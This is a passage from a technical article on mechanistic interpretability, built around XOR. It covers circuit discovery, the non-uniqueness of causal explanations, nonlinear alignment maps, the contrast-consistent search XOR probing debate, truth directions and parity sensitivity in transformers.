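The two changes for XOR cancel, so a researcher who averages the signed effects over many inputs would conclude that a doesn't matter. Averaging the sizes of the effects shows that a always matters, but not that b decides the direction. AND and OR have the same averages as each other, so a researcher has to look at each value of b separately to distinguish them.

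The choice of inputs also affects which components a researcher finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares noising, which copies an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on a clean prompt, with denoising, which does the opposite. Suppose both bits are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. For AND, noising either bit changes the output, but denoising one bit has no effect because the other is still 0. The reverse is true for OR, where denoising either bit is enough to change the output.

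XOR outputs 0 for both of these prompts, so there is no difference to trace. Two prompts give different outputs only if exactly one of the bits differs. If the clean prompt has 10 and the corrupted prompt has 00, patching a accounts for the whole difference, and patching b does nothing because b is 0 in both prompts. The researcher needs another pair of prompts to discover that b matters.

Automated searches can miss inputs for similar reasons. ACDC, the method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), removes components one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. On a toy transformer containing an OR gate with both inputs at 1, it found only one input. Removing the first left the output at 1, so ACDC discarded it, and removing the second then changed the output. Of the two other methods tested, one also found only one input and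 the other found neither. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the same mistake for AND gates when a greedy search uses denoising.

If removal means setting a bit to 0, a search like ACDC would keep both inputs of XOR on 11, since removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. On 10, it would keep a and discard b.

### Two ways to write XOR

Even when a search finds both inputs, it still has to establish how the network combines them. XOR is true when "a or b, but not both" is true:

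(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b).

It is also true when "a without b, or b without a" is true:

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

The two formulas always give the same output but calculate different values on the way.

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

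An interchange from 11 into 00 can distinguish the two formulas. In the "but not both" formula, moving the value of a OR b from 11 into 00 changes that value from 0 to 1 while a AND b stays at 0, so the output becomes 1. In the "without" formula, both intermediate values are 0 on both inputs, so moving either one changes nothing.

The two-neuron XOR network with A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and B = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) follows the "without" formula. Another network, with neurons C = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and D = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), follows the "but not both" formula. We read its output, C − 2D, as 1 if it is above ½. C is above zero when a OR b is true, and D is above zero when a AND b is true. If we run the network on input 00 but give C the value it has on input 11, the output is 2, which counts as 1, as the formula predicts.

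Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions on which the network's output matches the formula's prediction. Two input bits give 16 combinations of base and source for each intermediate value. Each network has an IIA of 100% with its own formula. If a researcher mistakenly labelled neuron A "a OR b", the "but not both" formula would still predict 10 of the 16 outputs correctly, for an IIA of 62.5%. A score well above zero is therefore weak evidence for a formula, although a perfect score identifies the right one here.

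### Counting every explanation of a small network

Those two networks have no spare neurons, but trained networks usually do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues investigated whether the standard tests still lead to one explanation in trained networks. They trained small MLPs on logic gates so that they could check nearly every possible explanation, rather than stop searching at the first one that succeeded. Their XOR network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

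Some researchers first find a circuit and then work out what it computes. Others first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested both strategies with four searches:

1. **Circuits.** They listed the possible subnetworks and ran each one by itself, with everything else removed. A circuit is perfect if it gives the right answer on all the validation data.
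2. **Interpretations.** For each perfect circuit, they tried to label every neuron with a logic gate. A label is valid if some cutoff on the neuron's activation separates the cases where the gate should return 1 from those where it should return 0, given the labels already assigned to the previous layer.
3. **Algorithms.** They listed formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and are shallow enough to fit the network's layers. There are 56 of them.
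4. **Mappings.** For a given formula, they tried assigning its intermediate values to different groups of neurons and calculated the IIA. A mapping is perfect if its IIA is 1 for every intermediate value. They counted only minimal mappings, to avoid counting trivial variants of the same one.

A search of one XOR network found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Tests of just two hand-picked formulas on the same network found 159 perfect minimal mappings. Both formulas had perfect mappings, so the tests did not determine which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it is carried out.

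They then repeated the searches on many networks and target gates, including AND, OR and XOR. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These medians leave out the networks where the search found no valid explanation.

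Part of the increase comes from having more candidates to test. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons has 10 connections, so there are 1,024 ways to keep or remove them. A network with five neurons per layer has 40 connections, which gives about 1.1 trillion ways. A good test should still reject the additional candidates, but these tests accepted many of them.

The true numbers are probably higher. In the larger experiments, Méloux and colleagues checked only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components, because the rest were too numerous. They also assigned each gate in a circuit to a single neuron, which excludes interpretations that spread a gate over several neurons.

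Networks had fewer explanations when they learned several gates at once. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on one to six gates, with a separate output for each gate. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, but later changes were not statistically significant. This fits their expectation that learning more gates leaves a network with less spare capacity, though they didn't test that directly.

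More thorough training helped less. Training to a very low error modestly reduced the number of algorithms, but did not clearly reduce the number of mappings for each algorithm. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of 3 neurons. They searched the last part of the network, using the activations that real images produced there, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Joining any of these to the whole earlier part gives a circuit for the full classifier, so the full classifier has at least as many. The experiment shows that the problem can occur with realistic data, but it provides little evidence about wide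 layers because the part they searched is as narrow as the toy networks.

### Are the explanations really incompatible?

Scientists often accept several explanations of the same thing because each answers a different question or leaves out different details. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases. They call two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if they simplify the network in the same way but differ in the algorithm or in where the network implements it.

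This definition covers disagreements of very different importance. In another XOR network, which the paper describes in more detail, 4 of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings. The simplest two are

NOT (a AND b) AND (a OR b)

NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)).

Two of the four formulas mean "a or b, but not both", and they use the same neurons with some of the labels negated. The other two repeat one of these steps unnecessarily. None of the four is the "without" formula, so IIA did rule out a real alternative here. The mappings still differ in which of two neurons in the first hidden layer they assign to a OR b.

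One sparse circuit in that network shows another source of multiplicity. It has 24 valid interpretations, and a neuron in its first hidden layer is NAND (NOT AND) in 12 of them and NOR (NOT OR) in the other 12. Both labels fit because the neuron's activation is highest on 00, lower on 01 and 10, and lowest on 11. One cutoff separates 11 from the rest, which gives NAND, and a higher cutoff separates 00 from the rest, which gives NOR. The number of 1s in the input describes the neuron better than either label. The paper's definitions allow variables with three values, but its experiments use only binary ones, which creates some of the competing interpretations.

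That means the totals aren't counts of fundamentally different ways to compute XOR. But it doesn't explain everything, because the same network has 59 perfect circuits before anyone labels a neuron.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One response is that researchers can choose any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it. Méloux and colleagues point to an earlier dispute in which Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned that patching a direction in activation space can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that an explanation found this way still lets a researcher predict and manipulate the model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also links explanation to prediction and control, because it treats a computational explanation as an account of what would happen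 if things were different.

Whether this response works depends on what the researcher wants to predict or control. Both XOR formulas predict the output on every string, but they differ on whether deleting one neuron can turn XOR into OR. In the network with output C − 2D, deleting D does this. In the network with output A + B, neither deletion gives OR, because the remaining neuron computes only "a without b" or "b without a". A researcher who chose the wrong formula would expect an edit to work when it doesn't.

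Another option is to choose the simplest explanation, but in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, sparsity could not narrow the candidates to one. They also question why one extra node should rule out an entirely different explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where preferring the smallest circuit fails to pick out one explanation, but a better test succeeds. Two neurons, A and B, both copy an input bit X, and the output is A OR B. Keeping only A, only B, or both gives the right output. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out keeping both, but A and B play identical roles, so no preference that treats them alike can choose between them.

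Suppose X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, as an interchange with X = 1 would. The real network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only A in the same way. Only the explanation with both neurons remains, although a researcher who preferred small circuits would have rejected it.

The paper makes this precise by defining an interpretability task as a set of questions about the network, a set of allowed explanations and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences the researcher has decided don't matter. If at least one allowed explanation answers every question exactly, asking more questions can eliminate perfect explanations but never add any. When several remain, the paper recommends reporting all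 of them instead of picking one.

Méloux and colleagues also hope that stricter causal tests will help. They suggest requiring that an explanation account for all of a network's internal states, and that any component it leaves out have no causal role. These requirements would probably eliminate many of their circuits, since they judged each circuit only by its output after removing the rest of the network.

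Interchange interventions alone aren't strict enough, because the 159 mappings in the XOR network passed every one of them. In the example with two copies, the researcher also knew which neurons to change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding the right interventions is an open problem in large networks, where backup pathways may operate only on some inputs.

Researchers who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, whatever the tests can show, still need evidence that favours the true algorithm over the others. Such evidence may not exist. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

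### When the mapping can be arbitrarily complex

In the small XOR networks, a mapping assigned each variable to neurons. In larger networks, a variable may correspond to a direction or a more complicated pattern of activations, so researchers usually learn an alignment map. This is a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which should represent the variable. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. Most studies allow only linear maps.

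Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for that task. The proof makes four other assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs have different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
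- Every output is reachable from some setting of each layer's activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Two-bit XOR shows roughly why the result holds. If a layer has different activations for the four strings, one reversible map can convert them into coordinates for a OR b and for a AND b, plus others that identify the string. A different map can provide coordinates for a AND NOT b and for b AND NOT a. Swapping coordinates between two strings can create a combination that no real string has. The map can convert that combination back into any unused activations that produce the output its formula predicts. Both formulas then have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, regardless of how the network computes XOR.

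Sutter and colleagues tested how far this happens with maps they could train in practice. In one task, the input is four short vectors, and the answer is whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal", which is the negation of their XOR. They trained a three-layer MLP to do this almost perfectly, then tried to align it with an algorithm that makes the two comparisons separately before combining them. With linear maps, the IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the comparisons are no longer easy to find there. But the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer when they used nonlinear maps. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on an MLP with random weights.

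They also tested language models from the Pythia family on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the maps must have done much of the computation.

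An alignment may still be informative despite these results. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data. When they tested the language-model maps on names absent from the training data, the IIA was low, so testing a map on new kinds of input is one way to expose a false alignment. In the task with four vectors, an algorithm that copies the first vector to an intermediate variable had an IIA of only about 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to the maps not being powerful enough.

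Another option is to restrict the map to linear functions. On the largest Pythia model in the experiments, the IIA of linear maps followed the model's improvement during training much more closely. But this restriction assumes that the network represents the variable linearly, which is often what the researcher is trying to find out. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a strict limit may miss variables that the network uses, and a loose one may find variables that it doesn't use.

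Later work shows that linearity isn't a complete safeguard. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps connect causally unrelated features so that their combination behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the grammatical gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations of activation space were too inflexible for some tasks, but more flexible linear maps made such false pathways more likely. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

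### Do language models have several circuits too?

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can compare the ones their methods find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept the task the same and varied the input statistics in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found circuits with different components that were functionally interchangeable. On this evidence, finding different circuits for two kinds of input doesn't show that the model handles them differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of the analyst's choices and also found different circuits, but these were not interchangeable. Different circuits may therefore be versions of one mechanism in some studies and different explanations in others.

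How much circuits vary depends partly on the size of their components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention and MLP modules were consistent across inputs but largely the same for different tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from input to input. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used in a search with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit found, and proposes a method with stability guarantees.

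*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small study, comes closest to the exhaustive approach of Méloux and colleagues. Yavuz asked three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions that take two steps, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate step is Simba and the correct answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer is the intermediate step. This made the model prefer the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

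Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the model's preferred answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after looking at some of the results.

In a separate experiment on questions about capital cities, the result depended heavily on the type of intervention. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and the effect held on new questions. Replacing their activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons affected the output but carried no detectable information about which question was asked.

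The neurons selected for the two-step questions didn't combine like the inputs of XOR, where changing the second input undoes the effect of changing the first. Yavuz found that only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a joint effect that differed from the sum of their separate effects by more than the chosen threshold. But the method selected neurons by their individual effects, so it could have missed pairs that behave like AND, where neither neuron has an effect unless the other changes too.

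## Do language models represent XORs of their features?

A language model might represent the XOR of two features as a direction in its activation space, even where no single neuron or circuit explains how it computes the XOR. Suppose linear probes can read two features, a and b, from the model's activations, such as whether a sentence mentions Alice and whether it contains the word "not". If another linear probe can read a XOR b, the model has directions for combinations that nobody would think to look for. A probe trained to read a might then detect one of these combinations instead.

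### Why XOR needs an extra dimension

If the activations hold a and b on separate axes, a probe can read AND and OR by applying a threshold to a + b, but no threshold on a weighted sum of a and b gives XOR. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) notes that XOR and its complement are the only two of the 16 Boolean functions of two bits that can't be computed this way, and that adding one dimension makes them computable. If a third axis holds a XOR b, a probe can read all 16.

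The third axis can carry other information besides XOR. Let h(ab) be the average activation vector for each combination of a and b. If h(00) + h(11) = h(10) + h(01), the four averages form a parallelogram, and a linear probe fails on XOR for the same reason a single threshold neuron does. If the four averages don't lie in one plane, they are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a linear probe can separate any two corners from the other two. A small departure from the plane is enough if individual activations stay close to their averages.

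AND and OR also depend on this last condition. Suppose two coordinates are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, a is true when the first is above ½, and b is true when the second is above ½. Then a AND b is true in one quarter of the square, and no straight line separates that quarter from the rest.

### A dispute about finding knowledge without labels

The question of XOR directions arose from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2023 as a way to find what a language model knows without labelled examples. It has three steps:

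1. Write each question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations on both.
2. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, do the same for the "No" versions, and rescale both groups. This is meant to remove the information about which word ends the text.
3. Train a linear probe, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimize [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))². The first term makes the two outputs add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from answering ½ to everything.

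Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that every yes/no property of the questions satisfies them. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs h on the "Yes" version and 1 − h on the "No" version has zero loss. Its output is the XOR of h with whether the text ends in "No". The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them.

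Their experiments suggest that training often does find them. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews and ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. CCS and two simpler methods had been good at identifying whether a review was positive, but adding the words reduced their accuracy to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly.

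In another experiment, each prompt included Alice's opinion of the review, and the methods found her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself. Whether the two words match is the negation of an XOR.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, doubted that the banana result was possible. Let the random word be D = ±1 and the final answer be L = ±1. Step 2 removes L. D remains but is the same for both versions of a question, so a probe that reads D can't give them opposite answers. The product D·L changes sign between the two versions, but it is the XOR of D and L, so a linear probe can read it only if the model has an extra dimension for it.

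Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that language models do represent this XOR linearly. He suggested that doing so helps them, because later layers can read any Boolean function of a and b from directions for a, b and a XOR b. He didn't claim that models linearly represent the XOR of every pair of features. He also pointed out that CCS needs an XOR even when it works as intended. The statement "The sentiment of this review is positive" is correct when its last word matches the review's sentiment, so a probe for correctness has to compare the two.

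### Marks's experiments

In January 2024, Marks tried to prove Shah wrong. He used statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and their negations, about 1,500 of each, some true and some false. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. This gave every statement three binary features: whether it starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether it is true.

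Marks ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B and recorded the layer 14 residual stream at each final full stop. He trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%. Probes for the XORs of these features had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including the probe for "Alice" XOR "not", which he had chosen because he could think of no reason for a model to compute it.

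Only accuracy on the test statements shows that a linear probe can read XOR from the activations. The training set had about 2,400 statements, and each activation vector has 5,120 numbers. With so many dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training data. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* discusses this consequence of Cover's theorem.

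Chance is also too low a baseline, because a probe that computes "Alice" OR "not" agrees with XOR on three of the four combinations and so scores 75% without any XOR direction. As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter arrays, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the sizes of its weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the shuffled model, but the probe for their XOR did no better than 75%. The XOR direction in the original model therefore seems to depend on training.

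Marks also applied the normalization used in CCS, subtracting separate averages from the negated and non-negated statements. Probes could then no longer read "not", but they could still read its XOR with "Alice" and its XOR with truth, as the banana result required. The results were similar when the names came at the end of the statements, and when the statements were replaced by random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

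The replies to Marks include some informal evidence on how general the result is. One commenter tried "Alice" XOR sentiment on 100,000 Amazon reviews with an unnamed internal model. Probes read each feature with over 90% accuracy but reached only 75% on the XOR, the same accuracy that predicting OR would give. Others reported that probes on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one stage of its training. The first commenter called the Amazon result preliminary, and none of this work went through peer review. Marks's own work was also informal, and some of his control probes scored well below 50%, apparently because the small training and test sets were not independent. The problem disappeared when he used 10,000 inputs.

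A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of Marks's test on newer models or with sparse autoencoders. The evidence for XORs of unrelated features therefore comes mostly from one model and a few artificial datasets.

### What an XOR direction does to a probe

If models represent arbitrary XORs, it is surprising that linear probes ever work on new kinds of data. A probe trained to read a on examples where b never changes can also use a XOR b, which on those examples is either identical to a or its exact opposite. If b later changes, the XOR direction gives the wrong answer.

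The damage this does depends on the XOR direction's salience, or how much activations vary along it. Suppose that a, b and their XOR, written as ab in ±1 notation, lie along perpendicular directions. The activations are then (a, b, s·ab) plus noise that is equal in all directions, where s is the salience of the XOR direction relative to the other two.

1. In training, b is always +1. The average activation is (1, 1, s) when a = +1 and (−1, 1, −s) when a = −1.
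2. The two averages differ by 2 along the first direction and 2s along the third. The best probe weights the directions in the same proportion, (1, 0, s).
3. Its score is therefore a + s²·ab. On the training data this equals a(1 + s²).
4. When b changes to −1, the score becomes a(1 − s²).

The margin shrinks to (1 − s²)/(1 + s²) of its training value. If s = 1, the score is only noise, so accuracy falls to 50%. If s is below 1, the score still has the right sign on average, but noise can more easily reverse it. The table shows the effect when the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of ½.

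| Salience of XOR, s | Margin after b changes, relative to training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after b changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 99.8% | 50.0% |

The XOR direction improves accuracy in training, so the problem doesn't show up in the training results. The researcher can fix this by including both values of b in equal numbers. The contributions of ab then cancel, and the probe gives that direction no weight. But the researcher would have to do this for every feature whose XOR with a is represented by the model, including features nobody has thought of.

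Weak XOR directions can also add up. Suppose 16 features stay constant in training, and the XOR of each with a has a salience of only ¼. Together, these XORs double the training score from a to 2a. The score falls to a if half of the features change, and to zero if all 16 change. This fits Marks's observation that probes usually get worse gradually as data become less like the training data.

His data also contain examples of strong and weak effects. A probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on ordinary statements worked less well on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied this second failure in several models, mainly LLaMA3-8B. They approximated each activation vector as

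μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The product τp is the XOR of truth and negation. The direction t_G separates true from false statements of both kinds, while t_P separates them in opposite orders for ordinary and negated statements.

A classifier trained only on ordinary statements learned a mixture of t_G and t_P and failed on negated statements, as the calculation predicts when XOR is highly salient. When Bürger and colleagues trained on both ordinary and negated statements, they could estimate t_G separately. Their lie detector then reached 94% accuracy on lies the model told in realistic scenarios, although it was trained only on simple factual statements.

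However, this XOR has an obvious meaning, which is whether the statement would be true without the "not". For "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar", the XOR records that "The city of Chicago is in Madagascar" is false. A model plausibly needs to work that out before it can judge the whole sentence, so the result doesn't show that models also represent XORs with no obvious meaning.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) measures this kind of transfer systematically. It divides eight conditions into two classes of four, trains a linear classifier on three conditions from each class, and tests it on the remaining two. It averages the accuracy over all 16 ways to choose the held-out pair. A classifier could do well on ordinary test data but badly on this measure if it relied on directions that reverse in the held-out conditions.

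### Why would a model have XOR directions?

**Interference.** A model may compute *a* slightly differently when *b* is present. One reply to Marks gave the example of attention heads that carry information about both features. Suppose one head attends to "Alice" and "not" and divides a fixed amount of attention between them. Its total output is 1 if either word or both are present, so it equals OR. If other heads write *a* and *b* in full, then the linear combination 2·OR − *a* − *b* equals XOR, even though no part of the model uses it.

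A universal-AND network from Newgas provides clearer evidence that XOR can be a by-product, because its training task involved only ANDs. For any two inputs, its neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights. Let B₁ and B₂ stand for the activations of neurons with one positive and one negative weight, and C for those with two negative weights. In a simplified version of the network that ignores the other inputs, B₁ + B₂ is 0.10 on 00, 0.15 on 10 and 01, and 0 on 11, while C is 0.05 on 00 and 0 otherwise. The XOR of the two inputs is therefore

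(20/3)·(B₁ + B₂ − 2C).

The absolute values of the weights in this formula add up to about 27, compared with 13 for reading one of the inputs. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, so Newgas argues that it will tend to produce a probe that reads the input rather than the XOR. This would explain how XORs can be readable without making most probes fail. With some settings and an L1 penalty, however, training may favor the XOR.

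XOR was readable in LLaMA-2-13B but not in Marks's shuffled version, which is evidence against the idea that any large network with enough nonlinear layers makes XOR readable by accident. But shuffling also removes learned structure that might help accidental XORs appear. Another commenter sent random bits through ten randomly initialized ReLU layers with skip connections. A probe could read the XOR of two bits when the input contained many copies of each bit, but not when each appeared only once. Trained models often store the same information in many places, so redundancy might explain the difference between LLaMA-2-13B and its shuffled version. However, the commenter doubted that real transformers are redundant enough, and the experiment was only a quick test on artificial inputs.

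Marks thought the most likely explanation was that probes read XORs from related features. Some ANDs are useful for a model to compute, such as "first name Michael and last name Jordan", and a probe that can read a, b and their AND can also read their XOR. The AND of "Alice" and "not" doesn't seem useful, but many other features might each correlate slightly with it, and a probe could combine them. Marks still found it surprising that such weak correlations would produce nearly perfect probes.

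Shah originally suggested that XORs make other functions easy to read later. XOR with "not" is an obvious candidate, since a negation reverses the truth of a statement. For this to explain XORs of unrelated features like "true" and "banana", a model would have to compute combinations in general, whether or not later layers use them. One commenter thought early layers might do this, and predicted that the unused XORs would disappear if training rewarded sparsity or compressed the model into a smaller one. Nobody in the discussion tested this prediction, although it is easy to test.

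*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) retrains a small transformer with the same random seed and data order, and measures how different parts of the training signal contributed to a feature. A feature can develop because it helps predict the next token, because later positions use it, or because all positions share the same weights. This method might show whether an XOR direction is a useful computation or a by-product.

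All four explanations are compatible with XOR directions being less salient than the features they combine. In Marks's data, "not" varied along the direction of greatest variation and "Alice" along the third greatest. Their XOR only began to be visible at about the sixth direction.

The explanations also suggest that XORs of many features should be rarer than XORs of two, since accidental effects get weaker and useful combinations get fewer. If a model represented every XOR of its features, 20 features would produce more than a million additional directions. By a theorem of Jürgen Forster, if n features can occur in every combination, perfect linear probes for all their XORs need at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. For 25 features that is 5,793, more than the 5,120 in LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream. The limit applies only to perfect probes for the full set of XORs, so it doesn't prevent a model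 from representing many XORs of pairs.

### Can the model read what the probe reads?

Marks called a feature "linearly represented" if a probe could classify it accurately, but said he would normally also require the model to use the direction, which none of his experiments tested. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes two weaker properties that people often confuse. A feature is represented linearly if the model stores it by adding a multiple of some direction to the activations, and linearly accessible if a linear probe can recover it. In the attention example, XOR is linearly accessible even though the model never adds an XOR direction to its activations.

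*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) shows that recovering a quantity with a probe can tell us little about a model's algorithm. It trained transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N in base B, given by ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B. Probes recovered the intermediate quantity B^D almost perfectly from the first layer, which is consistent with the models following the formula step by step. But probes could already recover much of this and other intermediate quantities from the same networks before training.

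A probe can also produce an answer that the model never computed. Suppose a small model has directions for XORs of individual words, such as whether a review contains "awesome" XOR whether the prompt ends in "positive". A probe that combines several of these could often detect whether the final word describes the review correctly, even if the model doesn't compute the review's overall sentiment. Marks suggested this as a reason CCS had worked on models he thought were too small for the task.

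To find out whether a model uses "Alice" XOR "not", a researcher could change the activations along the direction that encodes this XOR, leave the two individual features as they are, and see whether the output changes. If it didn't, the direction would still matter to anyone training a probe, but it wouldn't belong in an explanation of how the model reaches its answers.

### Features with more than one dimension

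When a, b and their XOR are equally salient, the activations alone don't determine which of the three is the XOR. The four combinations of a and b are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and each of the three features is the XOR of the other two, so any two can be treated as the basic features and the third as their combination. The corners can also be described with four different features, one for each corner, of which exactly one is active at a time. Differences in salience can be a reason to prefer one description over the others, but these differences are a matter of degree.

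This raises the possibility that some features aren't single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as different breeds of dog. The tetrahedron is reducible in the second way, because its corners are four alternatives that can't occur together. XOR therefore doesn't create an irreducible feature, even though it takes up a third dimension.

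Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders and examining the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another. A day's position on its circle has two coordinates that depend on each other, so neither is a separate feature.

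They also tested whether models use the circles, which the work on XOR did not do for XORs. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the model's activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activations with those for the other day. When they moved activations to points that no day occupies, Mistral's answers depended mainly on the angle.

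GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 questions right, about as many as expected from guessing. A model can therefore have an orderly representation and still not use it for a task it seems to suit. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

The two directions t_G and t_P suggest that truth may also need more than one dimension. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later studies that reach similar conclusions about refusal and truthfulness. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) examines how much of the truth representation one direction captures in 14 models, and preregisters a prediction about statements whose truth a model must compute rather than recall.

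## Can transformers and language models compute parity?

Researchers separately study whether a transformer can have weights that compute parity (expressivity), whether training finds them (learnability) and whether the trained network works on strings longer than those it was trained on (length generalization). Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Two layers are enough to express the parity of a whole string, but training is difficult and the trained network usually fails on much longer strings. The task becomes far easier when a model can write out intermediate steps.

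### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a Boolean function on a string is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. On 111, majority has sensitivity 0, because two 1s remain after any flip. On 110, its sensitivity is 2, because flipping either 1 changes the output and flipping the 0 doesn't. Parity on n bits has sensitivity n on every string, which is the maximum. The table gives the average over all strings.

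| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 |
| AND of all bits | 0.75 | almost 0 |
| Majority | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Parity of 3 chosen bits | 3 | 3 |
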